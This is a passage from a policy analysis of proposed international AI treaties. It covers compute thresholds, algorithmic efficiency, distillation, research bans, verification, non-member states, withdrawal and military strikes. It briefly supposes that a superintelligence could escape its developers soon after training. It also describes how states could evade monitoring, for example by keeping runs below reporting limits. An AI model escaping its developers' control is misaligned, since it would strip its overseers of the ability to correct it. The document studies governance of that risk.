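Scher and colleagues use a rate that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. Over that period, the computation needed for a given ability fell to about a third each year. At that rate, the time t in which a run of 10²⁴ FLOP shrinks to 10²² follows from:

3ᵗ = 10²⁴ / 10²² = 100, so t = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

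At DeepSeek's training speed, a run that takes 16 days on 2,048 chips would take about three weeks on 16 chips if it needed only a hundredth of the compute. Under the MIRI agreement, an army could own and use 16 chips without telling anyone.

Most newer estimates are faster, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached the score with less computation than any before them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Epoch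 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

The table shows what each rate would do to the MIRI agreement's limits on training and on undeclared chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² | H100s that match 16 of a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 5.3 |
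| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years | 1.6 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 1.5 years | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average, 2023–2025 | 1.1 years | 0.3 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the limit on the size of undeclared clusters would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

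These rates are very uncertain. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, it would imply an absurd 244-million-fold improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but it calls the method "quite unreliable".

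MIRI's figures also measure catching up, meaning how little compute developers need to match an earlier model's performance. Part of the reduction in compute comes from copying stronger models. A treaty that stopped anyone from building stronger models would remove this source of improvement for the most capable models, so progress towards superintelligence under a ban might be much slower than 20-fold a year.

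The agreement would also lose some of its force before it began. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the drafters imagine it taking effect in one to two years. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, then after a two-year delay a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP from the time of drafting. The drafters admit they would be "taking a gamble" that nobody can train superintelligence below their limit.

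### Whether a cap slows progress by itself

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM to reach the same accuracy at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. At very small scales, better algorithms may have achieved less over a decade than better chips did.

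If future discoveries follow this pattern, a cap on training compute would also limit what developers gain from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI abilities stagnate once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. But it adds that researchers with a fixed supply of compute might learn to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. A government with a secret cluster would have a strong reason to fund that research.

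The evidence doesn't show which effect would be stronger at 10²⁴ FLOP. The transformer comparison used experiments of up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, a million times less, and Epoch AI doubts that anyone can safely extrapolate that far. The cap probably slows progress, but a negotiator could not responsibly assume that it stops progress.

### Gains that a training total leaves out

A developer can get better answers from a finished model by running it for longer, letting it work through a problem in many steps or try several solutions. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to generate about 13.5 trillion tokens of reasoning, the length of 100 million books. An intelligence agency could use that much compute to find weaknesses in foreign networks, and none of it would count as training.

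Miotti's treaty defines compute to include the processing power used to "deploy, and run" AI, but its thresholds count only the compute required to develop a system. *Keep the Future Human* also limits the running of AI, through its cap on speed. Its chip controls could also meter a model's use, so that the model stops when its allowance runs out unless the remote governor grants more. Scher and colleagues let existing models run on monitored chips.

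Post-training, the training done after the first large run, has a similar effect. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. With one 20-fold improvement, a model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ban, might perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI agreement limits the size of post-training runs, but the gain depends mostly on the method. The agreement's list of approved techniques applies only above 10²² FLOP.

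Better prompting can also improve an old model without any training. The MIRI agreement leaves prompting out of its definition of the methods used to create leading models, but Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable. Miotti's treaty lists such methods as a reason to revise the thresholds.

The way to build a capable small model with the least compute is often to train it on a large model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. An army with 16 H100s could load a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V3 into their memory, use it to write 238 billion tokens of military analysis, and then train a new 7-billion-parameter model on that text with 10²² FLOP. Writing the text would take at least five weeks,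 and the training about three more. The MIRI agreement would not require the army to report either step.

A model trained on text written by another model, its teacher, would probably be weaker than that teacher. This kind of training spreads existing abilities to more places and smaller computers, which matters more for an agreement about weapons than for one about superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* would also count the teacher's compute, if an inspector could prove which model had written the text.

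An entirely new training method might need very few chips. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. Miotti's ban on human-level AI would cover a system built that way, whatever its size, but the treaty's reports on large concentrations of chips would give no warning of it.

The table compares how the drafts treat each gap, using ControlAI's national brief for its licensing plan.

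| Gap | 2023 compute-cap treaty | ControlAI's brief | *Keep the Future Human* | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model for longer | Not counted | Large data centres need a licence | Speed capped | Allowed on monitored chips |
| Training after the first large run | Counted, but with no rule for adding it up | Closer review if abilities rise significantly | Counted | Up to 10²³ FLOP in one run |
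| Learning from a stronger model | No rule | No training licence below 10²⁵ FLOP | Teacher's compute counted | Teacher's compute not counted |
| New methods that need few chips | Banned if they produce human-level AI | Some abilities banned at any size | Safety rules and liability | Research banned |
| Military use of an existing model | Banned if the model is above 10²⁴ FLOP, human-level or otherwise highly dangerous | Application licence, if the law covers armies | Allowed within the caps | Allowed |

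The last row describes the largest omission for anyone worried about military AI. A limit on training does not apply to an air force that uses an existing model to choose targets. Miotti's treaty bans the use of any model above its threshold, and of human-level or otherwise "highly dangerous" AI whatever its size, but a small, specialised targeting model might fall under neither ban. A government could comply fully with the MIRI agreement and still automate much of its army, although an agreement against superintelligence can reasonably leave targeting to other treaties.

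Leaving the use of trained models unregulated is safe only while existing models are fairly harmless. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte, which would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the MIRI agreement allows in an undeclared cluster. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would therefore have to monitor even very small clusters.

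### Hooker's critique and the first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, divides the case into three claims: compute is a poor guide to ability, ability is a poor guide to risk, and FLOP are awkward to count.

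One of Hooker's examples applies closely to the treaties' compute limits. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released about seven months later, outperformed it but took only about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped Falcon 180B but allowed Llama 3 8B.

Risk also depends on where people use a model. A small program that recognises vehicles from a drone may kill more people than a huge chatbot that answers questions about tax. No compute threshold can cover the drone program without also covering the chatbot.

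Heim and Koessler accept much of this and would use compute only as a first filter. Hooker's examples count less against a filter than against a ban. If a filter selects Falcon, its developer loses some time to an evaluation, whereas a ban would forbid anyone from building it. Both fail if they miss Llama, but a regulator that uses a filter can add other triggers. The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* uses compute as a filter and provides for audits of a developer's security and management as well as its models.

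Hooker would replace fixed compute thresholds with ones that change as the field advances and combine compute with other signs of risk. That approach suits a regulator who wants to examine the most advanced models of the day, but not a ban on superintelligence. The treaties need a threshold that falls over time, and one tied to the largest current models would rise as companies built bigger ones.

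Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Hooker's first point. Epoch AI reports that models improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and attributes much of the improvement to better data. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal note, warns that more efficient designs could make definitions based on FLOP unsustainable. The transformer results, however, suggest that scale still matters a great deal for getting the full benefit of a new design. MIRI argues that compute would track ability better under its agreement than it does now, because the agreement would restrict research on algorithms. This is plausible, but it makes the training limit depend on a separate and much more intrusive rule.

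### Regulating the developer

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposes regulating AI developers instead of individual models. The rules might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. They would cover the developer's whole operation, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its staff.

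Counting a laboratory's total computation each year would close several gaps. A laboratory that trained twenty models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each would stay below the treaties' ban threshold every time, but its annual total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total could also include running old models and generating training data, so the laboratory would gain nothing by moving computation from one category to another.

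A spending limit is hard to apply to governments because it is unclear which organisation to count. A defence ministry spends far more than any plausible limit, mostly on things other than AI. If the limit applied to individual laboratories instead, the ministry could stay under it by dividing its work among ten of them. Foreign inspectors would also have to see secret budgets, and spending is easier to disguise than a few thousand chips.

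Spending is an even worse basis for a ban with a low threshold. At DeepSeek's price, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.6 million, which many small companies could afford. A spending trigger low enough to catch every project of that size would also cover thousands of organisations with no interest in advanced AI. The Carnegie proposal suits domestic rules for a few leading companies better than a treaty meant to find one secret project.

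### How the drafts change their thresholds

Miotti's treaty relies on annual review meetings in Geneva to revise its limits. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold a year, keeping the same level of protection would mean lowering the ban from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³ at the first meeting, 10²² at the second and 10²¹ at the third. The ban would then have reached the treaty's oversight threshold, and small university projects would be illegal.

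The treaty has no voting rule for these meetings, so it is unclear whether one government could block a reduction. The agency that the parties promise to create would later take over setting both thresholds. It could also lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues provide a faster procedure. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of undeclared clusters or the boundaries of banned research. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves it.

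Suppose tests showed that a new method made runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP dangerous, and the Director-General lowered the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If the Chinese army had planned a run of 5 × 10²³, China could refuse to extend the change, and the threshold would return to 10²⁴ on the thirty-first day. If China had declared the project, it would gain little by refusing, because the American inspector could still refuse to approve the run. But a secret run of that size would then count as an unapproved run instead of a breach of the ban.

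Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it equally allows a government to block stricter ones. As algorithms improve, the rules become looser in effect if the thresholds stay the same. Negotiators could make the thresholds fall automatically each year unless the council agreed to stop them. A veto would then keep the thresholds falling. But nobody knows the right rate, and a schedule based on the faster estimates of algorithmic progress would soon prohibit harmless work.

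To inform its decisions, the technical body may test any model that developers train within the limits and learn how capable a model a given amount of compute can now produce. The tests would cover only declared models, so they would not reflect a method that an army had discovered and kept secret. All the parties meet for a review conference every three years, and in that time a tenfold yearly improvement would compound to a thousandfold. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter.

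ControlAI's safety board could lower its thresholds without waiting for a conference of states. *A Narrow Path* also describes a long-term hope of developing a "metrology of intelligence", a science that could measure ability directly, which would make compute less important as a substitute measure. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his caps to account for better algorithms.

### Banning the research

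Lowering thresholds cannot work forever, because they would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop the improvements themselves. Article VIII of the MIRI agreement restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body sorts this research into controlled research, which governments must monitor and disclose, and banned research, which they must not conduct or permit. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities.

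The ban on research exists to protect the training limit, but it applies to the content of the work rather than the computing power used. A mathematician who works out a better training method on paper may have done banned research without using any. Officials must decide whether an idea would "significantly increase" the abilities of general AI, which brings back the disputes about capability and purpose that a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. A navy could describe a new learning algorithm as sonar research, and inspectors would need to understand the algorithm to dispute that.

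Compute limits would help only a little in finding such work. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and one H100 could run the largest in less than an hour. The MIRI agreement's oversight begins at 10,000 times the size of that largest experiment. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need large runs to test them. The training cap would slow those tests, and inspectors might notice an unfamiliar method in a declared run.

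In the United States, a ban on research by companies and universities would face a constitutional obstacle. Courts presume that the government may not stop publication in advance, so the government would probably have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Government laboratories are easier to restrain because a president can order them to stop, but it is difficult to convince anyone else that they have stopped.

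### Reaching classified laboratories

The research ban binds the state as well as its companies, so it would legally cover a secret army laboratory, and the text does not exempt intelligence agencies. To check compliance, Article IX suggests interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. But a researcher's own government may supervise the interview, and few people would admit to secret work in front of an official from their own ministry.

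Barnett expects any government that bars inspectors from its military data centres to bar them from its classified research programmes too. This is a problem even if the government has no such programmes, because rivals cannot confirm that it has none.

Tracking people may work better than visiting buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. If fifty of those people took unexplained government jobs, a foreign intelligence service would probably notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A research ban would make this clue less useful, since researchers who complied with it would stop publishing too.

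A small group with no public reputation would be much harder to find. Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of Britain's GCHQ invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. They needed little more than pen and paper, and the agency kept their work secret until 1997. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could develop a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

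A government may soon need even fewer people if AI systems can do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. By October 2026, leading companies were reporting that AI had sped up their own research (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). An agreement signed now that exempted existing models would leave armies free to run systems that already help with AI research.

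Tadepalli models how far this could go if the amount of compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. AI progress keeps accelerating by itself only if AI systems take over new research tasks quickly enough and also become efficient enough at the tasks they already do. This happened in 49% of simulations over the plausible range of values. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a treaty would impose, so the chance under the MIRI agreement should be lower. Still, the result suggests that holding the number of chips constant may not prevent AI progress from accelerating.

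Interviews and employment records would not reveal a classified cluster where an old model was designing better training methods. Power meters might show only that the chips were in use. To enforce the research ban there, inspectors would have to read the model's output, and an intelligence agency would resist that even more than having its chips counted.

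## States that never join and states that leave

If Russia refused to sign the MIRI agreement, its army could train a model of any size without violating the agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Article 35 adds that such a state takes on a duty only if it expressly accepts that duty in writing.

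Countries outside a treaty could overtake those that have paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Carlsmith estimates from the rate at which algorithms improve that a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years.

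Treaty members can decide what to sell to a non-member state's military and whether their citizens may work for it, though they cannot command it. The MIRI agreement would also let them attack its data centres.

### Denying chips to outsiders

Article I of the MIRI agreement allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-members are not bound by this, so in practice the article is a promise among members not to supply them. Under Article VI, members normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make chips. During the Cold War, Western governments similarly used a committee called CoCom to keep semiconductors and other goods with military uses from communist countries.

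Article VI also covers ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Members may sell these to outsiders only with the technical body's authorisation. Such chips go into phones, cars and weapons, so an outsider's army might have trouble buying parts for its radios. Members' chipmakers would also lose sales and would probably lobby for generous authorisations.

Export controls do not affect chips that an outsider already owns. If an army outside the agreement had 2,000 H100s that lasted four years, it could complete about 87 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at DeepSeek's rate, or a single run of 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 46 years on the same chips. Denying chips to outsiders is therefore a good way to keep them from very large runs, but it cannot hold them to the agreement's own limit.

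An outsider could also rent chips in a member country, but its training there would be subject to the usual monitoring and approvals. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could go further by refusing to rent chips to outsiders or even cutting off their access to finished models.

In a post about countries that stay out of the treaty, MIRI worries as much about researchers as about chips, because a few leading researchers could greatly strengthen an outsider's programme. Members would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, and researchers who did banned work abroad would risk arrest. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a foreign army to hire.

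The same post proposes rewards for joining, such as access to the members' computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring, and import bans on AI services from countries that stay out. These measures would mostly affect civilian companies. An army laboratory sells nothing abroad, so an import ban would influence it only if the country's companies persuaded their government to join.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues would model this on Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

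*Keep the Future Human* also combines export controls with technical help for members, but its chip controls could reach further. A large cluster would need regular permission from the remote governor wherever it was, so a foreign army that bought the chips would be accepting outside control even if its government had not signed the treaty. But an army could refuse to install the necessary software on chips it already had, and it would have a strong reason to look for a supplier whose chips had no governor.

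Aguirre's plan has no clause on the use of force. It opens with an American pause, during which the United States would warn other countries that host AI development that it might resume training unless they took similar steps. The warning gives countries that fear an American lead a reason to cooperate, but it also means one determined hold-out could end the pause.

### From sanctions to air strikes

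Under Article XII of the MIRI agreement, if an outsider trains dangerous AI, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency they may skip these steps. As a last resort, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging the project with cyberattacks, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre.

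As MIRI explains in its summary, Article I requires members only to assist reasonable measures against outsiders or not to impede them. Members therefore do not have to attack anyone. Brazil, for example, could stay out of an American strike, but it could not lawfully obstruct a reasonable one.

A member that wants to strike needs "credible evidence" but no vote by the Executive Council. It must publish what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. It may not use the attack to change a government or take territory. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a council of fifteen would decide by majority, and no member would have a veto.

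Article XII is poorly worded for non-members. It applies to activities "in violation of" the agreement's other articles, but a country cannot violate an agreement it never joined. The phrase is evidently meant to cover activities that would be violations if the country were a member.

On that reading, a harmless military project, such as a sonar model trained by a non-member's navy, could become a target because Article II presumes that unauthorised large training runs aim at superintelligence. A member's navy could ask for an exception beforehand, but the draft gives non-members no way to apply for one. Other countries would still have to show that an attack was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult if they knew the model was for sonar.

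Members promise not to retaliate for a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression, but outsiders make no such promise. If the United States bombed a Russian military data centre, Russia, which has nuclear weapons, could claim a right to defend itself. Carlsmith warns that relying more on attacks raises the risk of war between great powers. The threat of attack is most credible against countries that cannot hit back, so it would do least to restrain the outsiders with the strongest armed forces.

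Threatening to attack a state could also leave its membership open to legal challenge. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state accepted it because of an unlawful threat of force. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of the rules on war finds that the ban on imposing treaties through such threats has been highly effective. A government that joined to avoid air strikes could later argue that its signature was never valid. Trade sanctions do not raise this problem, because the article covers only force.

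### Whether self-defence covers a training run

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI agreement could not lift this ban, because the Charter overrides other treaties. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on Article 51. They argue that the threat from superintelligence is so large and could develop so fast that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

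The legal objection is that a training run is not an armed attack, and the government responsible may intend no harm. Many lawyers accept that a state may act before an attack begins, but only if the attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The test requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

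Israel made an argument much like the drafters' after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, saying it could not safely wait until Iraq had a nuclear weapon. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

The drafters' point about speed somewhat strengthens Israel's argument. A country can still deter a rival from using a nuclear weapon after the rival has built it. But if a superintelligence could escape its developers soon after training, other countries might have no later chance to protect themselves. When judging whether a threat is imminent, some lawyers already consider whether a state faces its last chance to act.

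That argument is weak for a run just above the ban threshold. Companies had trained dozens of larger models by mid-2025, and none of those models had attacked a country or escaped in the way the drafters fear. A government planning a strike would need evidence that a particular project was close to superintelligence. Its legal case would get stronger as the project advanced, but it would have less time to stop the project.

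A state can also plead necessity under international law, which may suit the danger better because the drafters mainly fear an accident. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that was leaking oil outside British waters, and no government protested. But a state cannot use necessity to excuse aggression, and bombing a working data centre in another country is much closer to aggression than bombing an abandoned ship.

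The Carnegie Endowment study notes that governments have often been more permissive than the law about strikes on weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states will sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but other governments' tolerance does not make an attack lawful.

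The Iranian case also shows a practical drawback of military strikes. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors under a law it had passed in response to the attacks. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, policymakers are still asking whether Iran could and would rebuild its damaged programme. Strikes on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips but leave the engineers and copies of the model, and give the state a stronger motive for secrecy.

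The drafters concede in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to revise the text. They also argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty contains, so writing down the conditions is better. This argument reasonably supports the limits in Article XII, but it does not establish that Article 51 allows the attacks.

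### Reporting outsiders to the Security Council

The Security Council could lawfully bind states outside the treaty, because every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 the council ordered all states to adopt laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including those states outside the relevant treaties. It could impose a compute limit in the same way, and authorise sanctions or force against a country that ignored the limit.

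Miotti's 2023 treaty relies on members reporting to the Security Council. Article II requires them to report any "individual or group" that they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI. The phrase clearly covers a company or a terrorist organisation, but unless the treaty adds "or State", a government could argue that it does not cover another state's army.

The UN Security Council does not have to act on a report, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto action. China could therefore block any measure against its own army. Permanent members can also protect friendly states, as Russia did in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea.

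Miotti's treaty provides no alternative if the council is deadlocked. It forbids members to transfer models above the ban threshold, but it has no rule against selling chips. A member could therefore sell a non-member's air force enough chips to train a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though it could not transfer such a model itself. This gap could be large at first, since the treaty takes effect after only two ratifications.

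In announcing *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI calls for a response to AI risk that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed". The plan's main offer to reluctant countries is a share in the results of GUARD, the joint laboratory. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique, objects that the plan "mostly abstracts away" from political enforcement and incentives. The objection seems strongest for armed forces, because an army that wants a secret advantage over its rivals gains little from research that all the members share.

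### Leaving with the chips

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed its exit took effect the next day because it had nearly completed a notice period in 1993 before suspending that withdrawal. It kept its reactor and spent fuel and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. UN sanctions followed, but according to the Belfer Center its arsenal is still growing. Other governments have not solved the problem of withdrawal. In *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), the Vienna Group of Ten, which has eleven member states, still listed "discouraging withdrawal" among the treaty's issues.

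North Korea took 45 months to go from withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to testing a nuclear weapon. A country that left an AI treaty with 2,048 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 days. Miotti's treaty would allow this after six months' notice, since it does not require a departing state to give up any hardware.

Article XV of the MIRI agreement requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must hand over its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The state can still be a target of Protective Actions after it leaves.

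For the United States, leaving would mean giving up El Capitan, its nuclear-weapons supercomputer, and the machines in its advanced chip factories. China could also veto any plan to put American chips under someone else's control, which would leave the United States with the option of destroying them. Neither country's armed forces seem likely to accept this. But exempting military computers would defeat the treaty's purpose, because El Capitan alone could complete a banned training run in about a day.

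A smaller country with no chip industry might accept the terms more easily. But a country that already had a large military cluster would lose more by joining and then leaving than by never joining, because states that never join have no legal duty to give up their chips. The exit rule could therefore discourage some of the countries whose membership matters most.

A government is most likely to want to leave when it suspects another party of cheating, which is also when the rule is hardest to accept. Suppose China became convinced that the American army was secretly training a superintelligence. If China withdrew, Article XV would require it to disable its own clusters while the United States kept its chips. China might instead invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets a state suspend a treaty if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position. It could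 then stop complying without formally withdrawing, and would argue that the duty to surrender chips had never begun.

A non-member's army can also push members to leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while at war, so it announced it was suspending the treaty. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that this was unlawful, since the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and its negotiators had rejected a proposal to allow suspension during wars with non-members. The MIRI agreement has no such wording, so a member threatened by a non-member's military AI would have more room to claim a right to suspend the agreement.

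Scher and colleagues mention ways to make leaving harder that don't depend on the departing government's cooperation. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or members could keep important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them. Carlsmith similarly suggests building approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them if the agreement collapsed. These arrangements might work for commercial data centres, but an army that depended on its computers in wartime would be giving its enemy a way to turn them off.
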